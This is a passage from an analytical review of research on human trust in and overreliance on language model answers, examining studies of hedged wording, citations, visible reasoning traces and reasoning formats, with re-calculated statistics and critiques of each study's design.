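The team recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs, English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw very hard geography questions with only the opening words of a response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer themselves. The team multiplied the share of strongly worded responses that people relied on by the share that were wrong, and called the product overreliance risk.

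| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded responses that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak, than in English, where only a few per cent were. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers. Bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged response in Japanese than in English, presumably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge conveys less doubt. A developer who translated an English warning word for word would therefore give Japanese users a weaker one. In Mandarin, 80% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were strong, and 18% of the answers that contained strong expressions were wrong. The study did not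 measure reliance in Mandarin because the models generated too few weak expressions.

The study calculated the overreliance risk rather than observing people rely on wrong answers. Participants never saw the answers, and the error rates come from a different set of questions. The calculation also covers only strongly worded answers. The risk per question would depend on how often a model uses strong wording, which differs greatly between languages, and would include the errors that people accept in hedged answers.

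Whether people relied too much is also debatable. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, and people relied on 66% of them. By the inequality for when to accept an answer, relying on all of them would be better than ignoring them unless a wrong answer did about eight times as much harm as a right one did good. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 38% of its strongly worded English answers, which lowers that threshold to 1.6 times. Participants didn't know which model they were dealing with, and the same level of reliance could be too low for GPT-4o and too high for Llama. They could also look the answer up, which makes not relying on the model a better option than the inequality assumes.

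GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were somewhat more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Its error rate was about 19% over all English questions and 11% for strongly worded answers. For the Llama models, strong wording hardly predicted accuracy. A reader who has learned to trust one model's confident answers may therefore be misled when she switches to another.

### Whether citations raise trust

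Many chatbots now add links to their answers. Readers can check a citation, unlike confident wording, so citations could in principle help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, presented at the AAAI conference, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their choice to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the team cut to at most three sentences.

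Each participant saw either no citations, one, or five after every answer. For roughly half of the people who saw citations, the links were the top Google results for the text of the answer. The others got links from earlier participants' questions, which had nothing to do with their own. The Google search ran after GPT-4 had answered, so even the relevant links were not sources for the answer.

Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation, compared with no citations. People trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with relevant ones.

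It is less clear that irrelevant citations also raise trust, although the paper's abstract states that the increase held even when the citations were random. Subtracting 0.268 from 0.394 (the same two figures before rounding) gives random citations an advantage of about 0.13 points over no citations, which is not much more than the standard error of either estimate (about 0.09). The analysis also seems to treat ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Ding and colleagues report only one direct comparison between random citations and none, and it covers only answers whose citations people checked. Those answers scored 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference could be due to chance.

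People checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about one in ten. The team counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which made the web address appear. In the group with one citation, 24 of 96 people checked at least once, and in the group with five, 59 of 101 did. Most readers of random citations therefore had no way of knowing that the links were irrelevant. Those who did check saw only an address, which sometimes reveals the subject of a page but doesn't show whether the page supports the answer.

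Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's description of trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. On their reading, people check the answers they already doubt. But participants chose what to check, so an unconvincing web address could equally have caused the doubt. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning which citations people look at.

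More surprisingly, people who uncovered a random citation did not rate the chatbot's later answers any lower. If a person cited a page about party etiquette to support a claim about the Moon, we would normally trust their next claim a little less too. Perhaps participants blamed the link rather than the answer, or didn't look at the address closely enough to notice that anything was wrong.

Ding and colleagues did not verify whether the answers were correct, so they can't say whether citations made trust more or less accurate. The random links could not have been useful evidence, and the relevant links could help only people who read the linked pages. For the nine in ten answers whose citations nobody checked, the extra trust came just from seeing a citation.

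### Judging what else a model can do

Besides judging the answers they get, people have to decide which questions to give a model, and they usually do so after seeing it handle a few others. Predicting what a person can do in this way works fairly well. Someone who watches a colleague solve a differential equation can assume that he can do long division, because people learn division first, but a language model's abilities do not have to follow that order.

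For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people predicting from the answer to one question how well a respondent would do on another, across 79 kinds of task. The predictions were regular enough that software could forecast them from the text of the questions. But models did not always succeed and fail where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

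A stronger model can do more harm than a weaker one. Suppose a weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people give it only 20 questions out of 100, and it gets 19 right. A much stronger model impresses everyone who tries it, so people give it all 100 questions, and it gets 85 right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the weak model yields a net benefit of 19 − 9 = 10 units and the strong one 85 − 135 = −50. The strong model may well be better on every kind of question, but it does more harm because people's expectations have risen faster than its accuracy.

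In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reworking texts. Questions that people found easy were generally also easier for the models. But the newer models made some mistakes even on the easiest questions, and people could not be counted on to notice them. The older models had often avoided questions they could not answer, whereas the newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. People who checked these answers frequently overlooked the errors on hard questions.

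Both studies cover models from 2023 or earlier, and error rates have changed a great deal since. The concern remains, because it depends on where a model's errors fall and how visible they are. When a model makes fewer mistakes, its users also have fewer chances to learn where the remaining ones are.

Physicians might be expected to judge a model's medical abilities better than most people. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, CHI 2026) compared physicians' opinions of six models, including DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, with the models' scores on medical benchmarks. The models worked through nine clinical cases by questioning a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis with reasons and set out the principles of treatment. Three physicians with different levels of expertise also analysed each case.

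Xu and colleagues edited all the analyses into a uniform style to reduce the influence of polite or elaborate writing. Then 37 other physicians each evaluated at least one group of three cases. They ranked the nine analyses of each case and scored every analysis from 1 to 5 on seven aspects, such as the logic of the questioning, the accuracy of the diagnosis and the soundness of the reasoning. The team calculated a "Perceived Capability Score" for each model from the scores and rankings.

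This score rose with benchmark performance, but at a diminishing rate rather than in the straight line they had expected. The same benchmark gain raised the score less among the best models than among weaker ones. Physicians' opinions therefore contain some information about measured ability. It is hard to tell from six models how much the line bends, since one or two of them could produce most of the curve.

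The flattening doesn't prove that physicians undervalue the best models. Standard benchmarks mostly ask for an answer to a fixed question, while these physicians also considered how a model gathered evidence and whether its treatment plan was complete. A model can score higher on benchmarks without improving at either of these. The physicians also disagreed a good deal with each other. On three of the nine cases, their agreement was below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such disagreement tends to average out small differences between models.

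The physicians also saw the reference diagnosis next to each analysis, which patients and most users don't have. The study therefore shows how physicians value an analysis when they know the right answer, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong diagnosis if they hadn't seen the correct one. Although it used models from 2025, it doesn't repeat the measurements of Steyvers and colleagues, because nobody stated a probability that an answer was correct.

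### Undertrust and informed judgement

People notice differences in quality when they can compare an answer with something they understand. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people English passages that a system had supposedly translated into Chinese and back, though the team had prepared the output in advance. One version was easy to read but left out much of the original, and in the other a researcher had restored much of what was missing. Participants read either simple stories or extracts from an old translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* with very long sentences. Everyone saw the original text next to the output.

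People rated the more faithful version of the simple stories 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale, but for Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* the difference was only 0.02 points. Compared with the faithful version, the easy version had lost about as much in both cases. Its overlap in content words with the original was lower by 0.34 for the stories and 0.31 for the *Meditations*. People had the evidence on the screen both times, but apparently could use it only when they understood the original well enough.

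After reading two passages, participants who were given the stories trusted the system more to translate accurately in the next task if the translations they had seen were faithful. Faithfulness made no such difference among those who read the *Meditations*. People can thus learn something about a model by trying it on material they understand, but if they don't understand the material, they may form an opinion that has little to do with the quality of the model's work.

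The study has three weaknesses. Mao and colleagues tested the two versions in separate periods instead of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as their familiarity with AI. The stories and the *Meditations* also differ in subject and style as well as in difficulty. A single rating of overall quality doesn't show whether readers of the *Meditations* missed the omissions or noticed them and preferred the easier text anyway.

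The experiments of Steyvers and colleagues also show signs of informed judgement. When people had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, the model was right only 39% of the time, compared with about 50% over all the questions, so they tended to depart from the model where it was weaker. But their own answers in these cases were right only 33% of the time, so they would have got more questions right by always choosing the model's answer. Outside the experiment, people with the same doubts could have consulted a textbook or asked someone who knew the subject.

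Undertrust is easier to find when people have an opinion of their own. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with an AI that was right adopted its advice only about a third of the time. Readers without an opinion of their own can also trust too little if an answer's wording makes them doubt it. When the wording of GPT-4o mini's trivia answers matched the model's internal confidence, readers still had a calibration error of 0.111, but a related measure that counts only overconfidence fell from 0.084 to 0.008. Most of the remaining error must therefore have been underconfidence. The model's internal confidence was too low on these questions, and wording that conveyed it accurately made readers too doubtful as well.

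## Whether visible reasoning informs readers or only persuades them

A reader can use a model's reasoning to look for mistakes, but the same reasoning may simply make her more willing to believe the answer. Researchers who suspect that it mainly persuades people argue in three steps:

1. People accept more of a model's answers when they can see its reasoning.
2. They accept more of the wrong answers as well as more of the right ones.
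3. Reasoning therefore doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Visible reasoning can persuade readers to accept more wrong answers and still inform them, by helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reader who sees only the answers accepts 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. When she also sees the reasoning, she accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. She accepts more of both, but her d′, a measure of how well she separates right answers from wrong ones, rises from 0.25 to 1.03. To show that reasoning only persuades, researchers have to measure acceptance of both right and wrong answers and find that d′ has not improved.

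The argument goes back to earlier AI systems, whose explanations highlighted parts of an image or listed the factors that influenced a prediction. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined how explanations affect the performance of people working with AI. Palod and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations make people agree with an AI whether or not it is right. Fernandes and colleagues cite it for the idea that explanations can support complex reasoning, and they predicted that people who saw a model's reasoning would solve more problems. They also cite Eiband and colleagues (2019), who found that explanations with no real content can influence trust in a system.

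Language models give readers an argument in ordinary prose. Such an argument may be more persuasive than a highlighted image, but it also gives readers more to check.

### How much reasoning raises acceptance

The best evidence that reasoning raises acceptance comes from *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), in which 752 people decided which job candidates to hire. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined the correct decision. Participants worked out what mattered from ten past decisions. For each new candidate, they made their own decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned money for every correct decision but got no feedback between candidates.

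For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the model saw only ratings of education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, and the team told them that the model did not have it. The team had calibrated the task so that the model would be more accurate than people who saw the same two ratings, but less accurate than people who saw all three.

One group saw a notice that the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. A second group also saw extensive reasoning, which reached the recommendation by three routes. A third group saw a brief version with only the first route. The team condensed both versions from Gemini's own reasoning, as commercial products do. The text appeared word by word.

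| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from the first 20 to the last 20, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In both halves of the experiment, participants agreed with the recommendation more often when it came with reasoning. The smallest increase, from 88.7% to 90.0%, could be due to chance, but the increases among the last 20 candidates are too consistent for that. They are also small, since four percentage points over 20 candidates is less than one extra agreement per person. Chen, Gao and Liang call the increase a rise in trust, but they measured how often final decisions matched the recommendation, which is closer to reliance.

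Extensive reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations did make readers more confident, but even their long explanations were only about a paragraph. The effect of length may level off once a text contains one complete argument, since two more arguments for the same recommendation give the reader little reason to change her mind.

Palod and colleagues tested acceptance among people like the physics reader, who can follow a solution but can't produce one. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers by DeepSeek's R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The team randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

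- One group saw only the answer.
- Another also saw R1's raw reasoning trace.
- Another saw a summary of the trace in fewer than 250 words, written by GPT-4o mini.
- Another saw a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, written by the model DeepSeek V3.
- The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer, also written by DeepSeek V3.

People accepted 57.3% of answers when they saw only the answer, 64.5% when they also saw a reasoning trace, and 66.0% when they saw a one-sided explanation. The rate was 58.5% with a summary and 57.3% with arguments for and against. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so the seven-point difference between traces and answers alone could easily be due to chance. By itself, this study is weak evidence that reasoning raises acceptance.

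Fernandes and colleagues measured trust as an attitude. Their 559 participants each worked through ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions, with a chatbot beside the questions. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.61 among people who saw only the chatbot's answers, 3.83 among those who also saw a summary of its reasoning, and 3.80 among those who saw a full trace. People who saw reasoning thus trusted the chatbot more, by about 0.3 standard deviations, even though it was no more accurate. The team had chosen problems on which the models behind the chatbot each scored five out of ten.

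Together, the three studies support the claim that reasoning makes people somewhat more willing to accept answers, except when it argues against the answer as well as for it.

### Wrong answers as well as right ones

More acceptance is harmful only to the extent that people accept more wrong answers. Palod and colleagues report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers. They also report false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They do not report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from the two acceptance rates.

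| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

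People accepted more right answers when they saw a reasoning trace, but practically the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points.

These figures fit poorly with the paper's summary, which describes traces and post-hoc explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and says they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. As evidence that traces push readers towards accepting answers indiscriminately, the team cite the 54% of wrong answers that people who read traces accepted. That rate is high, but it was the same for people who saw no trace.

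False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, although the paper's introduction states that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the answer-only group did not know enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they recruited all five groups from the same population, so if the other groups did better, the explanations probably helped them.

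The study is too small to rule out an effect of traces on how often people accept wrong answers. Each group saw about 100 wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 percentage points less acceptance with traces than with answers alone to about 14 points more. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

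The hiring experiment provides stronger but indirect evidence. Its averages combine right and wrong recommendations, but they limit how the extra agreement could have been split between the two. A decision that agrees with a recommendation is correct only when the recommendation is, so one extra point of agreement can raise accuracy by at most one point.

For the first 20 candidates, extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 points, so it raised accuracy by 2.0 points at most. From the first 20 candidates to the last 20, accuracy rose 3.2 points less with extensive reasoning than without reasoning. Accuracy on the last 20 must therefore have been at least 1.2 points lower with extensive reasoning. Agreement on those candidates was 4.4 points higher. If w of these points were agreement with wrong recommendations, and the rest agreement with right ones, accuracy changed by

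(4.4 − w) − w = 4.4 − 2w.

For this to be −1.2 or lower, w must be at least 2.8, so well over half of the extra agreement was with wrong recommendations. For brief reasoning, the same calculation shows that at least 2.35 of the 4.0 points of extra agreement were with wrong recommendations.

The estimate is rough, because the differences in accuracy have a sampling error of about one point. It also assumes that reasoning did not lead people to reject more of the wrong recommendations among the first 20 candidates. If it did, their accuracy may have started higher, which would explain part of the smaller rise. The estimate still suggests that reasoning can lead people to accept bad advice when they have the information to reject it.

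Earlier in the experiment, when people and the model had the same two ratings, the model was more accurate. Chen, Gao and Liang report that the same persuasion made people slightly more accurate at that stage, because they agreed with the model more often. Agreeing with it reduced their accuracy only when they had better information than the model.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The d′ values calculated from the exam study are higher in all four groups that saw some form of explanation than in the group that saw only answers, and highest in the group that saw raw traces. Traces also lowered c, which means they made readers more lenient, so they seem to have both informed and persuaded them. Arguments for and against raised d′ almost as much without making readers more lenient.

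In the figures Palod and colleagues report, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with arguments for and against, summaries, or traces than with the answer alone, although with traces the difference for wrong answers was only 0.2 points. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write that this was true only of arguments for and against.

However, the differences in d′ are all uncertain. The difference between showing traces and showing answers alone is 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The interval is calculated as if all the judgements were independent, but each person made eight, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The paper reports no significance tests for its percentages.

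The choice of problems adds to the uncertainty. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, two with right answers and two with wrong ones. This makes the comparison between groups fairer, but half of the judgements of wrong answers then depend on just two problems. Traces would seem more informative than they usually are if one of these two contained an obvious blunder, and less informative if both were unusually convincing. The study therefore gives no good reason to believe that traces fail to inform readers, but it can't establish that they do.

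The case for showing arguments on both sides is similarly uncertain. People who saw them accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers, while those who saw only answers accepted 52 of 96. With about 50 people, a difference of seven answers could easily be due to chance, and d′ was nearly the same for these arguments as for traces.

Whether traces or arguments for and against serve readers better also depends on how much harm errors do. Compared with traces, the arguments led people to accept about seven fewer wrong answers in a hundred, but also about seven fewer right ones. The arguments are therefore better if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good. But once the harm is about one and a half times the benefit, readers in all five groups would do better to accept nothing, because this model was wrong half the time and no group told right answers from wrong ones well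 enough to make up for it.

An argument against an answer isn't always evidence that the answer is wrong. DeepSeek V3 had to give reasons for and against an answer even when the answer was right. In one of the paper's examples, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any in the solution. A careful reader could learn to tell such hypothetical errors from real ones, but another reader might just become more doubtful.

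An earlier study of fact-checking provides some evidence that explanations can create general doubt. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared several aids, including retrieved text, a model's explanation and contrastive explanations that argue both sides. People were less confident with either kind of explanation than with retrieved text, both when their judgements were correct and when they were wrong.

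### What people find helpful

Palod and colleagues also asked participants, after each judgement, whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw traces. The raw traces were rated lowest even though they were the only text that R1 had generated on the way to its answer. The one-sided explanations, which were rated highest, were written by a different model that had been given the answer in advance.

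The percentages for traces are detailed enough to recover the number of judgements behind them:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace rated helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Trace rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They told right answers from wrong ones mostly when the trace had not helped them, accepting about half of the right answers and fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. The researchers describe this as distrust caused by poor explanations, which happened to benefit readers because most of the answers in those cases were wrong.

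But a confusing trace may also be useful evidence. A model that is failing to solve a problem might change its approach several times or contradict itself, and a reader who can't follow the trace has some reason to doubt the answer. This would fit the finding that people found 62 of 100 traces helpful when the answer was right and 51 of 100 when it was wrong. For one-sided explanations, the figures were 84 and 82. A model asked to defend an answer can do so fluently whether the answer is right or wrong, so its fluency is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

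This interpretation is tentative because the difference for traces could be due to chance. People also rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had just rejected the answer. In that case, the rating is a result of the judgement and can't explain it.

If confusion in a trace is informative, summaries may remove some of that evidence. GPT-4o mini was told to make the summaries very concise and clear, which would tend to remove hesitation and false starts. People discriminated somewhat worse with summaries than with traces, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Traces and summaries also differ in length and layout, and *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares layouts directly.

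### Confidence in one's own answers

Fernandes and colleagues had a much larger sample and found no improvement in discrimination. After each logic problem, participants stated how confident they were in their answer. The average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.586 with answers alone, 0.587 with summaries and 0.562 with full traces. None of the other measures of discrimination differed reliably either.

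The comparison between answers alone and summaries is the cleanest because both groups used GPT-5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC extends about 0.04 in either direction, so summaries can't have helped or harmed discrimination much in this setting.

However, this AUC measures how well people judge their own answers, while the d′ values from the exam study measure how well they judge the model's. Reasoning might help someone notice that the model is wrong but leave her unsure which of the four remaining options is right. She would have judged the model correctly, but her confidence may not match her own results any better. The finding counts against the idea that reasoning makes people better judges of their own work, but it is only indirect evidence about how well they judge the model's.

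Test scores are also a poor measure of persuasion here. Participants solved 6.18 problems out of ten with answers alone and 6.11 with summaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was right on half of the problems, so people who accepted more of its answers would gain on some problems and lose on others. The similar scores could therefore mean that summaries didn't affect how often people accepted the model's answers, or that summaries made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

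Fernandes and colleagues also asked people who saw reasoning to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were in the model's answer after reading it. The average was 77 for summaries and 78 for full traces, although the model was right only half the time. If people used the scale as a probability, they were overconfident by more than 25 points. But the researchers didn't ask people who saw only answers, so the reasoning may not have caused the overconfidence.

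People who read full traces scored clearly lower, solving 5.46 problems, about 0.7 fewer than people who saw only answers. Both groups thought they had solved 7.9, so those who read full traces overestimated their results by more. Someone who copied every answer from the model would have scored exactly 5, so the result suggests that full traces led people to follow the model more closely and add less of their own judgement.

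The experiment can't isolate the effect of the trace, though, because the full-trace group also used a different model and interface. Since GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, these participants used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that does. The team selected problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the models may still differ in how they write and which of their errors are persuasive. The full-trace interface hid the final answer behind a button until the trace was complete, and participants could continue without pressing it. The summary group saw the reasoning and the answer together.

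Fernandes and colleagues argue that hiding the answer should have helped people by giving them time to think for themselves, so full traces may do even more harm than they appear to. That is possible, but people who had read a long trace might also have felt they already knew the answer, or misread the model's conclusion. An experiment that used one model for both the traces and the summaries, and revealed the answer in the same way for both, would settle the question.

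The team also looked for the cause of the overestimation. People who saw reasoning found the chatbot more interesting and exciting to use, and those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. When the analysis included both enjoyment and trust, only enjoyment predicted overestimation. The team think people mistook a smooth, pleasant interaction for evidence that they had done well. But enjoyment and trust were closely correlated, and the study didn't control how much people enjoyed the chatbot, so the analysis can't show which, if either, caused the overestimation.

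### Which readers benefit

The persuasion argument is supposed to apply most strongly to people like the physics reader. In the exam study, before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows how often they then judged the model's answer correctly.

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
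|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who could not solve the problem judged answers best, and had the lowest false trust, when they saw a raw trace. Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against an answer to people who are not confident that they can solve a problem. Those arguments produced the best results for people who thought they might solve it, but not for people who could not.

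By contrast, people who said they knew the answer did worse with a trace or with arguments on both sides than with the answer alone. This is plausible, since someone who has already solved a problem needs only to compare her answer with the model's, and reading a long argument may lead her to abandon a correct judgement. But these are small subsets of a small sample. The 63.6% for traces could represent as few as 7 correct judgements out of 11, and the groups may have contained different people and problems. The figures justify repeating the study with many more participants, but they are a weak basis for advice to readers.

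A small experiment in a computer security paper found a large benefit from explanations. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to estimate how far one member of an online network trusts another, based on who trusts whom in the rest of the network. It then gave 20 volunteers 12 questions of this kind, with and without a model's explanations, and hid the model's final answer. With explanations, participants' accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%, though the paper doesn't make clear whether these are relative increases or percentage points.

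Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people make accurate decisions. They may well be right, because this task is unfamiliar to most people and an explanation can teach them a procedure, such as following a chain from one member to another or giving more weight to recent ratings. People can then apply the procedure to the network in front of them. An exam solution is much harder to check, because each step may depend on mathematics the reader doesn't know.

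But accuracy can rise even if readers get no better at telling sound explanations from faulty ones. Suppose someone answers 60% of such questions correctly by herself, then follows the reasoning of a model that is right 80% of the time. Her accuracy rises from 60% to 80% even if she never notices an error. The averages in *LLM4Trust* combine sound and faulty explanations, so they can't show whether people rejected the faulty ones. Hiding the final answer doesn't fix this, because an explanation can lead a reader to the model's conclusion without stating it. The result therefore shows that explanations can be useful when they are mostly right, which could be true even if they only persuade.

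In another small study, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer variations on an earlier question. With the model's explanation of its earlier answer, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Predictions improved most, by six percentage points, when the follow-up question changed the context, and did not improve for some other kinds of question. The study tested whether people could predict the model's answers, not whether they could judge if those answers were right. But people who understand a model's explanation could easily believe that they understand the model too.

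How people use the reasoning probably also matters. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to describe how they had worked with the chatbot and categorized the replies. Among those who saw full traces, 35% mainly took their answers from the model, 31% used the trace as a guide through the problem, and only 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's reasoning. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and some of them asked the chatbot to shorten or simplify it. Among those who saw summaries, 28% mainly took the model's answers and 29% worked out their own and compared.

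People who compare the model's reasoning with their own have a better chance of finding an error, because they can look where the two disagree. One participant in the summary group described doing this after a disagreement and keeping the original answer if the model was unconvincing. But participants chose their own way of working, so any advantage of comparing could also reflect greater ability or effort. People's general accounts of their habits are not much of a guide either, since those who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their own thinking when they worked with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

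The hiring experiment shows that deciding first is not enough to protect people. Every participant decided before seeing the recommendation and knew that the model lacked the rating for personality fit, but those who saw reasoning still made less use of that rating. The model's reasoning could discuss only education and experience, so it gave them no argument about personality fit to examine or reject. A manager who had been impressed by a candidate in an interview would read a careful case against hiring him that was easy to follow and seemed complete, but left out the impression that should have changed her decision.

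The evidence that reasoning misleads people is therefore strongest for readers who know something important that the model doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang caution that experts might respond differently from their participants, either because experts are more confident in their own knowledge or because the model's use of their professional vocabulary impresses them. The evidence that reasoning makes readers accept more wrong answers is much weaker for those who, like the physics student, know less than the model. The one experiment designed for such readers suggests that a raw trace may help them a little.

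## How the layout of the reasoning changes judgement

A model can present the same reasoning in several layouts, and a mistake may be easier to find in some than in others. Suppose a school buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 9 pencils away and divides the rest equally among 3 classes. The table shows six ways a model could work out how many pencils each class gets.

| Format | What the reader sees |
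|---|---|
| Direct answer | 13 |
| Chain of steps | Four boxes of 12 make 48 pencils. Giving away 9 leaves 39. Dividing 39 among 3 classes gives 13 each. |
| Several chains with a vote | Several chains like the one above, and a note of how many of them reached 13. |
| Plan, then execution | Plan: find the total, subtract the pencils given away, divide by the number of classes. Execution: 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39. 39 ÷ 3 = 13. |
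| Ordered subproblems | How many pencils did the school buy? 48. How many were left after it gave 9 away? 39. How many does each class get? 13. |
| Filled-in template | For goods that someone buys in packs, partly gives away and then shares out: (packs × size − given away) ÷ shares. Here: (4 × 12 − 9) ÷ 3 = 13. |

With the direct answer, the reader can check only the number. The chain shows each intermediate result and where it came from. A vote among several chains also shows how consistently the model gets 13, although the chains could all contain the same mistake. With a plan, the reader sees the whole approach before any arithmetic, but has to match each calculation to an item in the plan. Subproblems show which question each number answers. With a template, the reader can check whether the general method suits the problem and whether each value is in the right place.

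Suppose the model forgets the 9 pencils and answers 16. The reader will notice the error in a chain only if she remembers that the school gave some away. The missing subtraction might be easier to spot in a plan, because she can compare a short list of operations with the question. This is a reasonable argument for adding structure, but researchers devised most of these formats to make models more accurate, not to help readers.

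### Six formats compared

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong tested all six formats on 50 students recruited through announcements in university courses. GPT-5 generated the reasoning for school arithmetic, for questions that require combining several facts, and for logic and other puzzles. The team kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format.

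Each student worked on three problems of one kind and saw each problem in all six formats, in random order. For one problem they picked out the important steps, for another they looked for errors, and for the third they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning. For the error task, the team had inserted one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the traces. At the end, students chose the format they found most helpful overall.

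| | Votes for most helpful | Correct traces flagged | Faulty traces flagged | Faulty step found | Reliance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3.32 |
| Chain of steps | 11 | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 4.04 |
| Several chains with a vote | 0 | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 3.37 |
| Plan, then execution | 13 | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 3.88 |
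| Ordered subproblems | 11 | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3.52 |
| Filled-in template | 7 | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 3.54 |

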